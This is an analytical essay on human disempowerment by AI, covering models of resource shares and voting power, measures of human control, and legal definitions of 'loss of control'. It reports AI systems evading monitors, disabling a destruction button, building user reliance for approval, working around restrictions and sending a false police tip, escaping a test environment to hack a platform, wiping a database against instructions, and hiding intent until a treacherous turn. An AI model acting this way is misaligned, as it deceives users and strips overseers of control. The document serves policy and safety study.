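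In Mohseni's model, when both people and the AI could gain from continuing its development, a binding promise from the AI about future shares would remove people's reason to halt it. But the AI might later outwit whoever enforces the promise. Mohseni therefore wants people to secure such commitments while they can still stop the transition to more independent AI. Forethought is more hopeful and suggests that superintelligence could make contracts ironclad.

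Even if most AI systems respected the division, some could gain by ignoring it. Mohseni considers AI systems that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave a share x for people, and misaligned systems leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if σq is less than x.

Suppose x is 30%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 80% of their resources. The expected penalty is 40%, which exceeds x and so stops them from spreading. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned systems become more common. Misaligned systems then die out below a tipping point of 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 25%, but above it they take over and people's share falls to zero.

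A smaller human share is easier to protect in this model because AI systems gain less by taking it. If people asked for only 10%, the tipping point would be 75%. People might therefore have to choose between a larger share and a safer one.

The size of the human population can show the same tendency towards extremes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI systems that share the same technology and may fail together. People can choose to restore the systems that have helped them. A larger human population can restore more systems, so AI gains more by being helpful, which supports further population growth. If the population shrinks, AI gains less by being helpful, and the decline can accelerate.

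This feedback can run in either direction when AI can grow without people. Lo and Zhao find that if AI systems can't restore themselves, human decline weakens them too, which keeps them from driving the human population to zero. Dependence on people can therefore keep the human share above zero without keeping it at 30%.

### When 49% is a third of the power, and when it is nothing

Even a stable share can give its holder very different amounts of control. Suppose a world council decides everything by simple majority. People have 49 votes, a large bloc of AI systems has 49, and a small bloc has 2. No party can win alone, but any two can win together.

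The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often each party is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without it. Here there are three winning pairs, and both members of each are critical. If all three vote together, none is critical, because any two would still win. Each party, including the bloc with only 2 votes, is therefore critical in two of the six instances and has a third of the power.

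Now suppose the small bloc gives its votes to the large one. The large bloc then has 51 votes and wins every time. People still have 49 votes, but their power has fallen from a third to zero.

| People's votes | Large AI bloc | Small AI bloc | People's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | none | 100% |
| 51 | 49 | none | 100% |
| 49 | 49 | 2 | 33% |
| 49 | 51 | none | 0% |
| 30 | 70 | none | 0% |

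If there is only one AI bloc, people can lose 19 of their 70 votes without losing any power, then lose all of it when they lose two more. A forecaster who tracked only votes would see a gradual decline and could miss the moment when people lost control.

When this moment comes depends on the voting rule. If every decision needed 75 of 100 votes, people with 30 votes could block any decision but couldn't pass one alone. They would lose their veto when they dropped from 26 votes to 25.

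The index also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If the two AI blocs always voted together, people's 49 votes could never affect the result, even before the blocs merged. Whether AI systems are real rivals can therefore matter more than how many votes each has.

An economy can also have a sharp threshold at one half. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal economic power in a world where larger economies grow faster. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, unless a shared ideology or a binding commitment reassured them that it wouldn't split.

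Resources usually give more gradual control when their owners can use them alone. Someone who owns 30% of the farmland can decide what to grow on it. But even this control depends on collective decisions. Forethought observes that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly. A guaranteed 30% of the land is worth much less if the majority can forbid its owners to farm it.

### Whether a 10% share would be a catastrophe

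Suppose people permanently keep 10% of long-run resources and AI systems use the other 90% for things of no value. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much value people can get from a small share.

| How value depends on people's share | Value kept with 10% | Is it a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 10% | Yes, if losing 90% of the value is enough |
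| All or nothing, with a threshold of 25% | 0% | Yes |
| All or nothing, with a threshold of 5% | 100% | No |
| A tiny share is nearly enough | About 99.99% | No |

Value might rise in proportion to resources if, for example, two happy planets are twice as good as one. *No easy eutopia* estimates that our actions could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources and the other galaxies aren't put to extremely good use, an ideal society in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

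If the future's value is proportional to its resources, keeping 10% of them for certain is only as good as a 10% chance of keeping everything and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who holds this view should also prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed good society limited to our solar system. Most people would surely take the guaranteed society, which suggests that they don't value the future in proportion to its resources.

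The proportional loss is also smaller if AI systems do something worthwhile with their share. If people keep 10% of resources and AI systems use the other 90% half as well as people would, the total is 10% + 45% = 55% of what people could have achieved alone. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* went further, arguing that peaceful disempowerment isn't necessarily bad if AI systems deserve control over the future as human children do. Christiano warns that this generosity is itself a human preference, which AI systems won't automatically share.

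AI systems could also use their 90% in ways that are worse than leaving it unused. Forethought discusses threats, in which one party extorts resources from another by promising to create something the other hates. If AI systems carried out such threats on a large scale, the future could be bad overall even if people used their own share perfectly.

A threshold is more plausible for some kinds of control than for others. People who fall below Hirshleifer's survival minimum may lose everything, while those just above it can carry on. Votes can also have a threshold, since people with 10% of the votes could not block a decision that needed 75%, and the majority could then take their resources. So a 10% share of the votes could be worthless, even though the same share of resources could be more than enough.

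The argument that a tiny share is enough depends on how rich the future might be. If 0.01% of resources gives people 90% of what they want, and each additional resource adds less, then 10% could give them nearly everything they want. The 99.99% in the table comes from fitting the curve s/(s + k) to the 90% figure, where s is people's share and k is about 0.001%. Other curves would give different numbers for a 10% share, but always at least 90%, because people with more resources could leave some unused.

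*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) notes that the typical person today has almost no effect on the course of history but is reasonably happy, and finds meaning in work, friends, family and hobbies. This is good evidence that individuals can live well without much influence, but weaker evidence that humanity as a whole could, because people without influence today live under institutions run by other people, who need the same air, food and physical safety. If all people lost their influence together, the AIs in charge might not need any of these things.

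A comfortable share may also be insecure. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called this outcome a very fragile balance, because people would go extinct if AI valued them slightly less and gain real power if it valued them slightly more. Another commenter compared leaving the Earth some sunlight to a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, which costs almost nothing but usually doesn't happen. Someone else replied that people do make some effort to save endangered species, and that humanity would survive if AI systems spent a similar fraction of their resources on it.

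People who are satisfied with a small share may still care about what happens elsewhere. *No easy eutopia* considers a view on which good and bad things count separately and the good ones can add only limited value. On a natural version of this view, the future achieves less than half its possible value if as little as one part in 10²² of all resources goes to bad things. People could then flourish on their 10% and still regard the future as a catastrophe because of what AI systems did with a tiny part of the rest.

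## Measures of how much control people have

Nobody has measured what share of control people hold today. Researchers have tried to measure narrower things, such as how many goals a person could achieve, how much someone loses by relying on an AI adviser, and which groups can settle a decision in an institution. They have also counted how often chatbot conversations risk distorting someone's judgement.

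### Power as the number of goals within reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a person's power as their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, regardless of which ones they actually want. It proposes that developers give AI systems the objective of increasing this power, but its formulas for power could in principle also be used to track it.

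The calculation starts with a person's capability C for each possible goal. C is 1 if the person has already achieved the goal. Otherwise it is the probability that they will achieve it, reduced for delay. If someone has an 80% chance of success next year and each year of delay lowers C by 5%, C is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The probability takes into account people's mistakes and how the AI and everyone else will behave.

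One person's power I, measured in bits, combines these capabilities:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Someone who can certainly achieve any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring the capabilities gives more weight to reliability, so someone with a 50% chance at each of the eight goals has only log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1 but consider 2 the natural choice.

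The power of a whole population is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where ξ sets how much the formula protects the least powerful. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 3 bits each. Then P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If one of them rises to 6 bits and the other falls to zero, their powers still add up to 6, but P falls from 2 to about −0.02. With ξ = 3, if one person loses their only bit, no gain to seven others who also started with one bit can make up for it.

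A further formula covers the future. With its other settings at 1, long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[2^(−P₀) + γ2^(−P₁) + γ²2^(−P₂) + …]

where E is the average over possible futures and γ is the weight on each later period relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and there are two periods, a steady 2 bits gives L = 1.07, while 4 bits followed by none gives only 0.06. The formula therefore penalises a society that is powerful now but will lose its power soon. It does much less about distant losses. If people would otherwise have 2 bits every year forever, losing everything permanently in a hundred years lowers L by only about 0.0001 bits. Anyone using the formula to look for existential catastrophes would need a γ very close to 1.

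The formulas also measure people's power in absolute terms, not their share of control. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and tells a person the results, some of which only the AI can understand. The person gains power, but the AI may gain more. In another example, the AI usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help to people. People could therefore score highly even if they couldn't get rid of the AI.

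The score also depends on which goals go into the sum, since every goal counts equally. Choosing among a thousand breakfast cereals and choosing among a thousand constitutions are each worth about 10 bits. Comparisons over time are also a problem, because P falls by one bit whenever the population doubles, even if each person is as powerful as before. Statisticians could correct for population size, but they would still need a model of how the world works and how people pursue their goals. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and testing to later work.

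### The cost of relying on an adviser

A person can lose power to an AI that only gives advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and one adviser. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round and 19% after two.

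Oberman's disempowerment index is the value the person could have attained alone from the start, minus the value they can now expect with the adviser. Both values are judged by the person's original goals. The index has three parts:

index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Suppose someone could have achieved 100 points alone. Past advice has led them into a worse career, in which they could achieve only 90 alone, so displacement is 10. They now rely on their adviser so much that a hostile adviser could hold them to 70, so the channel loss is 20. Their actual adviser is fairly helpful, so they will reach 85, and the credit is 15. The index is 10 + 20 − 15 = 15, the difference between 100 and 85.

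If the adviser became more helpful and the person reached 100, the index would fall to zero. But the person would be just as dependent as before, because a hostile adviser could still limit them to 70. The channel loss is therefore a better guide to disempowerment than the index, which mainly shows whether the person is worse off.

Oberman also shows when an adviser that is rewarded for users' approval would gain by making them more reliant. In one example, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 points now because it is slightly less useful, but it also raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. If each later round counts 5% less than the one before, the first such message gains back 0.097 points in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so it is worth sending only in the longer one. A safety test that used only short sessions would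 therefore miss this behavior. In a relationship with no end, the adviser does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time.

These numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not come from real users. To calculate the index for a real person, researchers would have to estimate how their life would have gone without the adviser. The model also keeps the person's unaided skill fixed, so it leaves out the forgetting that Park and colleagues describe. It may overstate the loss, however, because people in the model never use advice to make a better plan of their own. A real driver who hears "turn left" may guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a different route.

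### Who can settle a decision

People in a parliament or a company make decisions together, so adding up such losses would not show who controls it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The report centres on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

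Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people. For example, a five-member committee that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. Their composition changes as AI systems replace people:

| People | AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
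|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The AI systems gain control when one of them replaces the third person, which gives them a majority. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so the change can be detected only by checking who is in them.

In the model, AI can erode human agency when people lose their places in decisions, when AI systems gain places, or when AI systems control the agenda by choosing which options people see. The last is the hardest to notice. If an AI picks three of twenty proposals for an all-human committee, people still hold every vote but can't choose any of the other seventeen. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine how the proposals reached the committee as well as who voted.

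Moon and Boudreaux also suggest measuring how far a society is from a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This end state is a poor match for human disempowerment. Three human ministers who must agree on everything would meet the definition. The committee of five AI systems, in which no person has a vote, would not meet it because the committee has ten minimal coalitions. In a multipolar scenario, tracking how many decisions still need a human's agreement would be more useful.

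Mathematically, the end state also doesn't have to be permanent. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says it might be permanent in practice because people would have lost skills, the AI systems might refuse to give power back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. Forecasters would have to measure these obstacles separately.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI handles. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose staff at a benefits office used to reject 8% of an AI's recommendations and now reject 2%. If the AI's error rate also fell from 8% to 2%, the staff may still be catching every mistake. If its error rate is still 8%, they are missing at least three-quarters of its mistakes. The office could tell which is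 happening by planting known errors and counting how many the staff catch. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

There is much more data on individuals. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential" (a risk that the conversation would disempower the user) and for signs that this had happened.

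| Kind of distortion | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

At a hundred million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

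The rates are rough estimates. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a "moderate" case marked "severe" would pass this test. Small errors matter when the true rate is so low. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would give a rate of 0.05%. Cases of actual harm are probably undercounted, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to tell it.

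To study the trend, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sensitive subjects also became more common, but this can't fully explain the trend, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Claude may have changed, since the rise roughly coincided with the release of new models. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about them, so a larger share of the ratings came from vulnerable users. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

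Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

### Why individual cases don't add up to a share of control

*Who's in Charge?* measures whether people understand their situation and act on their own values, not how much power they have. By this standard, a prisoner can be empowered. The data come from chatbot conversations, so they would leave out an official who lost a job to an AI and never talked to a chatbot. If AI systems ran every ministry while people used chatbots only to fix software, the measured rates of disempowerment could be close to zero.

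The rates could also be high without changing who governs. Thousands of people might send breakup messages they regret, which would harm them but not reduce parliament's power. The effect on society depends on who the users are and whether the AI pushes them in the same direction. Suppose 100,000 voters let a chatbot choose their candidate. If its advice splits evenly between two candidates, the result stays the same, but if it sends every voter to one candidate, that candidate gains a lead of 100,000 votes from the same number of conversations. A single finance minister who does whatever the AI suggests could have a larger effect than all 100,000 voters.

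The researchers also counted conversations rather than people, so a hundred severe cases might come from a hundred users or from five who return every day. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) evaluates how well AI assistants support human agency, but an assistant can do well on such a benchmark while employers replace its users with AI.

### What a measure would need to give a warning

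Suppose a government publishes the share of its important decisions that people could still make without AI. The latest figure is 60%, and it is falling by 4 points a year. Experts think recovery will become unrealistic somewhere between 30% and 50%. The figures are a year out of date when published, and training replacement staff takes three years, so the share falls 16 points between the date a figure describes and the date new staff are ready. To be safe, the government should have started training when the published figure was 66%, so it may already be too late. If it knew that the threshold was 30%, it could wait until the published figure fell to 46%, more than three years from now.

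A warning requires a measure that covers society's important decisions, uses the same method every year, and has a known relationship to people's chances of recovery. No existing measure does all three. *Who's in Charge?* has real data and a rough trend, but only for private conversations. Oberman derives exact thresholds for when an adviser gains from building reliance, not for when a society can no longer recover. Moon and Boudreaux's coalitions come closest because they apply to institutions and can be counted repeatedly, but the formal end state comes too late to serve as a warning.

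A useful measure must also be hard to game. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. A company could meet such a rule by giving people three of five committee seats, but still expect them to approve whatever the AI proposes. Planting errors in some proposals would help here too, as long as the committee didn't know which ones.

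Evidence about the threshold would be the hardest to get. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. If hundreds of hospitals and public agencies tested this, researchers could compare those that succeeded with those that failed. They might find that offices rarely recover once fewer than one employee in ten can do the work unaided. But a whole society that has lost its experts can't hire more from elsewhere, as an office can, so its threshold could come at a higher level of remaining skill than any single organisation's experience would suggest.

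## Loss of control in laws and official reports

Governments have begun to regulate AI before anyone has a good measure of how much control people have over it. Their laws and official reports mostly use the term "loss of control", which roughly means that AI systems operate beyond human direction, but the definitions vary widely. One American bill would apply the term to an AI system that breaks a single rule, while an international scientific report reserves it for systems that people could bring back under control only at enormous cost, if at all.

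### How the term entered policy

The worry that people could lose control of AI is almost as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments took it up in November 2023, when the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park signed a declaration warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (House of Lords Library).

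The summit also led to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, which described an active and a passive kind of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, either because somebody designed them to or because their goals conflict with what people intended. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing AI properly. For example, AI may make decisions too fast for people to check, or competition may push companies to automate more than they can supervise.

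The term spread quickly during 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models included it in July. On 29 September, California's governor signed a law that uses it, and two US senators introduced a bill that defines it. In October the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, spoke of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". The term probably appeals to officials partly because it lets them talk about losing control of AI without predicting that a machine will conquer the world.

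The term "loss of control" came into use before there was an agreed definition. In July 2025 RAND advised the UK government that governments and developers needed a clear, shared definition. Four months later, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) still found no such definition and proposed its own scale of severity.

### Six definitions

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", this would include a model that people can switch off but can't reliably direct.

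The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, which covers AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) instead describes systems "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". Scientists at the July 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai linked AI systems operating outside anyone's control to catastrophic and even existential risks.

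California's law, SB 53, includes "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" in its list of "critical safety incidents", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models. The law doesn't define "loss of control".

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the longest definition. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of seven things, including acting against its instructions, breaking its operators' rules, going beyond the scope they intended, pursuing goals they didn't intend, and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the seventh, a catch-all for other unpredictable behaviour, requires harm to humanity.

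| Text | Must the loss be irreversible? | Must the harm be catastrophic? | Control of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No | No, but the risk must be able to spread widely | A model |
| International AI Safety Report | Nearly: regaining control must be at least extremely costly | No, though the report concentrates on severe cases | One or more AI systems |
| Singapore Consensus | No, but there must be no clear way back | No | AI systems, and also society's institutions |
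| Shanghai statement | Not specified | The statement assumes that it could be | One or more AI systems |
| SB 53 | No | No, but somebody must die or be hurt | A model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No | An AI system |

The different purposes of the EU Code, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus explain their differences better than rival schools of thought do, since Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helped to lead the work on all three. A company that has to test a model needs to know what to test for, while a scientific report on extreme risks can leave everyday failures to another chapter.

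### Ways of being unable to get control back

An event can count as a loss of control under "no clear path" but not under "extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto thousands of servers, and nobody knows how to remove it. Three weeks later, an engineer finds a flaw that lets her delete every copy in an afternoon. For those three weeks there was no clear path to regaining control, so this was a loss of control by the Singapore definition. But regaining control turned out to be neither extremely costly nor impossible, so by the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, control was arguably never lost.

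If everyone instead knows that shutting down the internet for a month would destroy the agent, the path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly. This counts as loss of control under the wording based on cost, but not under the Singapore wording. The Singapore wording is easier to use during a crisis, because officials know whether they have a plan but may not learn until afterwards what regaining control would have cost.

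*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition for emergency planning because that definition leaves out everything short of catastrophic or existential risk. But the definition is about how hard it is to regain control, not how much harm the AI does. If an agent spread to the world's old phones and nobody could remove it, it would meet the definition even if it only played chess against itself and hurt no one. If planners want to cover only catastrophes, they need to add a condition about harm.

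SB 53 has the opposite gap. Its item on loss of control applies only if someone is hurt, but an injury reveals little about whether people can still stop the system. The item wouldn't apply if a model escaped its developer's control for good but hadn't yet injured anyone. If a hospital's AI ignored its instructions for ten minutes and a patient died, the item might apply, even though the staff regained control by unplugging the system.

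Whether an incident counts as loss of control also depends on who has lost it. If criminals steal a model and it does whatever they tell it, its developer has lost control of it. This isn't a loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*'s sense, because the criminals control the model. SB 53 treats theft of a model as a separate kind of incident.

Someone might also give up control on purpose. Suppose a programmer releases an agent with orders to earn its own money, pay for its own servers and ignore all later commands. The Singapore Consensus explicitly includes deliberate releases, and cites existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill may not cover this case. The agent is following its instructions and pursuing the goal its designer intended, so it does not meet most of the bill's seven conditions. It might still qualify if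 it subverted a shutdown mechanism, but the programmer may not have built one.

### A model or a society

All six definitions cover AI systems that escape human control. Only the Singapore Consensus also clearly covers a society that loses control of its own direction. It counts gradual disempowerment as loss of control, citing Kulveit and colleagues. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* sets aside passive loss of control but discusses some similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy.

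The Singapore text doesn't quite explain how its definition fits the gradual case. Every ministry in a country could use AI for its decisions, with each system obeying its minister and each minister able to switch it off at any time. No system would be operating outside human control, yet ministers might understand so little of what they approve that people no longer decide where the country is going. Calling this a loss of control requires looking at all the systems together and asking whether the ministers could realistically run the country without them.

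The EU Code could cover such a case in another way, because companies must consider risks to society as a whole, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power. But each company assesses its own model. If forty companies' models each took over a fortieth of a government's work, every company could truthfully report that its model was a small part of the problem.

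### What the definitions oblige people to do

The *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus and the Shanghai statement create no legal duties. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". All three can still influence the law if legislators borrow their wording.

The EU Code has more force. Signing is voluntary, but the Code is meant to help companies comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only about 5–15 companies. Loss of control is one of four risks a signatory must always assess. Before selling a model in the EU, the company must work out how people might lose control of it, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards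 and assess the model again. Outside evaluators must usually run tests too.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents, however, depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code sets no deadline for loss of control itself. If a model ignored shutdown commands for a week inside a laboratory but did no damage, this might count only as a "near miss", which the company should consider in its later risk assessments.

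In California, a loss of control that injures someone must be reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm ZwillGen gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. A developer that refused couldn't release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. These penalties don't depend on whether a loss-of-control scenario happens. The bill's definition of such a scenario only helps to determine what the department tests for, so at worst its breadth would lead testers to collect data on many trivial failures.

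The same breadth would matter more in a law that let officials switch models off. Two members of the House of Representatives proposed such a law, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model after a loss-of-control scenario, among other triggers, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Hiru News reports that the bill defines such a scenario as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. Whether an action qualified would then depend heavily on what officials considered risky.

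A rival bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), doesn't define loss of control. Its list of critical safety incidents closely resembles California's, but the item on loss of control leaves out California's mention of death or injury. Large developers would have to publish plans for identifying and responding to these incidents. If a company read "loss of control" as the Singapore Consensus does, its plan could cover almost no incidents, but under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition it might have to log thousands of events a day.

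Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework by late July 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Because the ban would depend on a system's traits, regulators could act before anyone lost control of it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill links a system's traits to loss of control, since its definition of superintelligence includes the potential ability to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

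### The October 2026 incident

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its AI model Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody at the company intended, including on sites run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune also covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

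This met the Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control in several ways. Claude went beyond the scope its operators intended, and if the restrictions it worked around were their rules, it broke those too.

The incident plausibly meets the EU wording as well. Anthropic could still modify Claude and shut it down, but a company whose model works around restrictions can't "reliably direct" it. A defender of the company could reply that a few failures among millions of tasks are compatible with reliable control, and the Code doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. The Code also defines a risk rather than an event, so the incident is better described as evidence that the risk exists. A false tip that did little damage probably wouldn't be a serious incident with a reporting deadline, but a company that had signed the Code should consider it in its next assessment of the model.

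The incident fails the Singapore test because Anthropic had a clear path to regaining control, which it took by cutting off internet access. It also fails the *International AI Safety Report*'s test, because losing live internet access during evaluations is an inconvenience, far short of an extreme cost. In California, it would not qualify unless somebody had been hurt.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether this case would count. Under the Kill Switch Act, it would depend on whether misleading a murder inquiry is "risky", which it could be if detectives believed the tip. Both American bills apply only to models above a certain size or cost, so they might not cover this version of Haiku, which is Anthropic's line of smaller models.

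The event that prompted the Kill Switch Act was more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the EU Code, a serious cyberattack of this kind would have to be reported to regulators within five days. The event still wouldn't meet the Singapore test if OpenAI could simply have switched the models off.

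Whether loss of control has already happened therefore depends on the definition. It probably happens every day under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, but the *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control as it defines the term.

### What lawmakers gain and lose

A law based on decisive strategic advantage would be almost impossible to enforce. Before banning a model, a regulator would have to show that the model could dominate the world, and a regulator that waited for proof might no longer be able to act. Loss of control can apply to a particular product or incident, so inspectors can ask a company whether its model shuts down when told to and what happened when it failed to.

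They can also use tests to attach numbers to the answers, whereas nobody knows how to run a comparable test for world domination. Suppose a model obeys all of 10,000 shutdown commands in a test. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers issue a million such commands a day, there could be up to 300 failures a day. A regulator could accept this for a travel assistant but not for a system that runs a power station.

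The wider definitions also let regulators learn from small failures, which is a good reason not to require irreversibility in an incident-reporting law. If companies had to report only when they had no clear path to regaining control, the first report would arrive when the government could do little about it. The narrower definitions suit risk assessment before release, when the company can still withhold the model.

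Lawmakers who rely on loss of control instead of decisive strategic advantage give up a built-in argument for why the result might be catastrophic. People who lose control of a model usually regain it. To conclude that a model threatens humanity, a regulator would also have to show that the model could resist correction and do great harm while resisting.

The term also directs attention to present behaviour. An AI waiting to make what Bostrom called a treacherous turn would pass the shutdown test every time, and its developer would have no incident to report. The EU Code partly deals with this by telling companies to look for deception and an ability to evade oversight. But the *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

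Decisive strategic advantage also covers a danger that loss of control leaves out, which is that a government or company might take over the world using AI it fully controls. Its engineers could direct, modify and shut down every model they owned, so they would meet the EU's standard of control even though everyone else had lost any say in the future. Lawmakers who want to prevent this need rules about who may hold such power as well as rules about keeping AI under human control.

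## Degrees of loss of control and the meaning of control

Most legal definitions treat loss of control as something that either happens or doesn't. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sorted it into three degrees. The mildest is "deviation", which causes some harm but is easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. "Strict loss of control" is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and the main example is human extinction.

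Deviations already happen. An AI coding tool wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues consider such events too small to call "loss of control". In their example of bounded loss of control, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people recover slowly after taking the systems offline.

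### Putting a price on it

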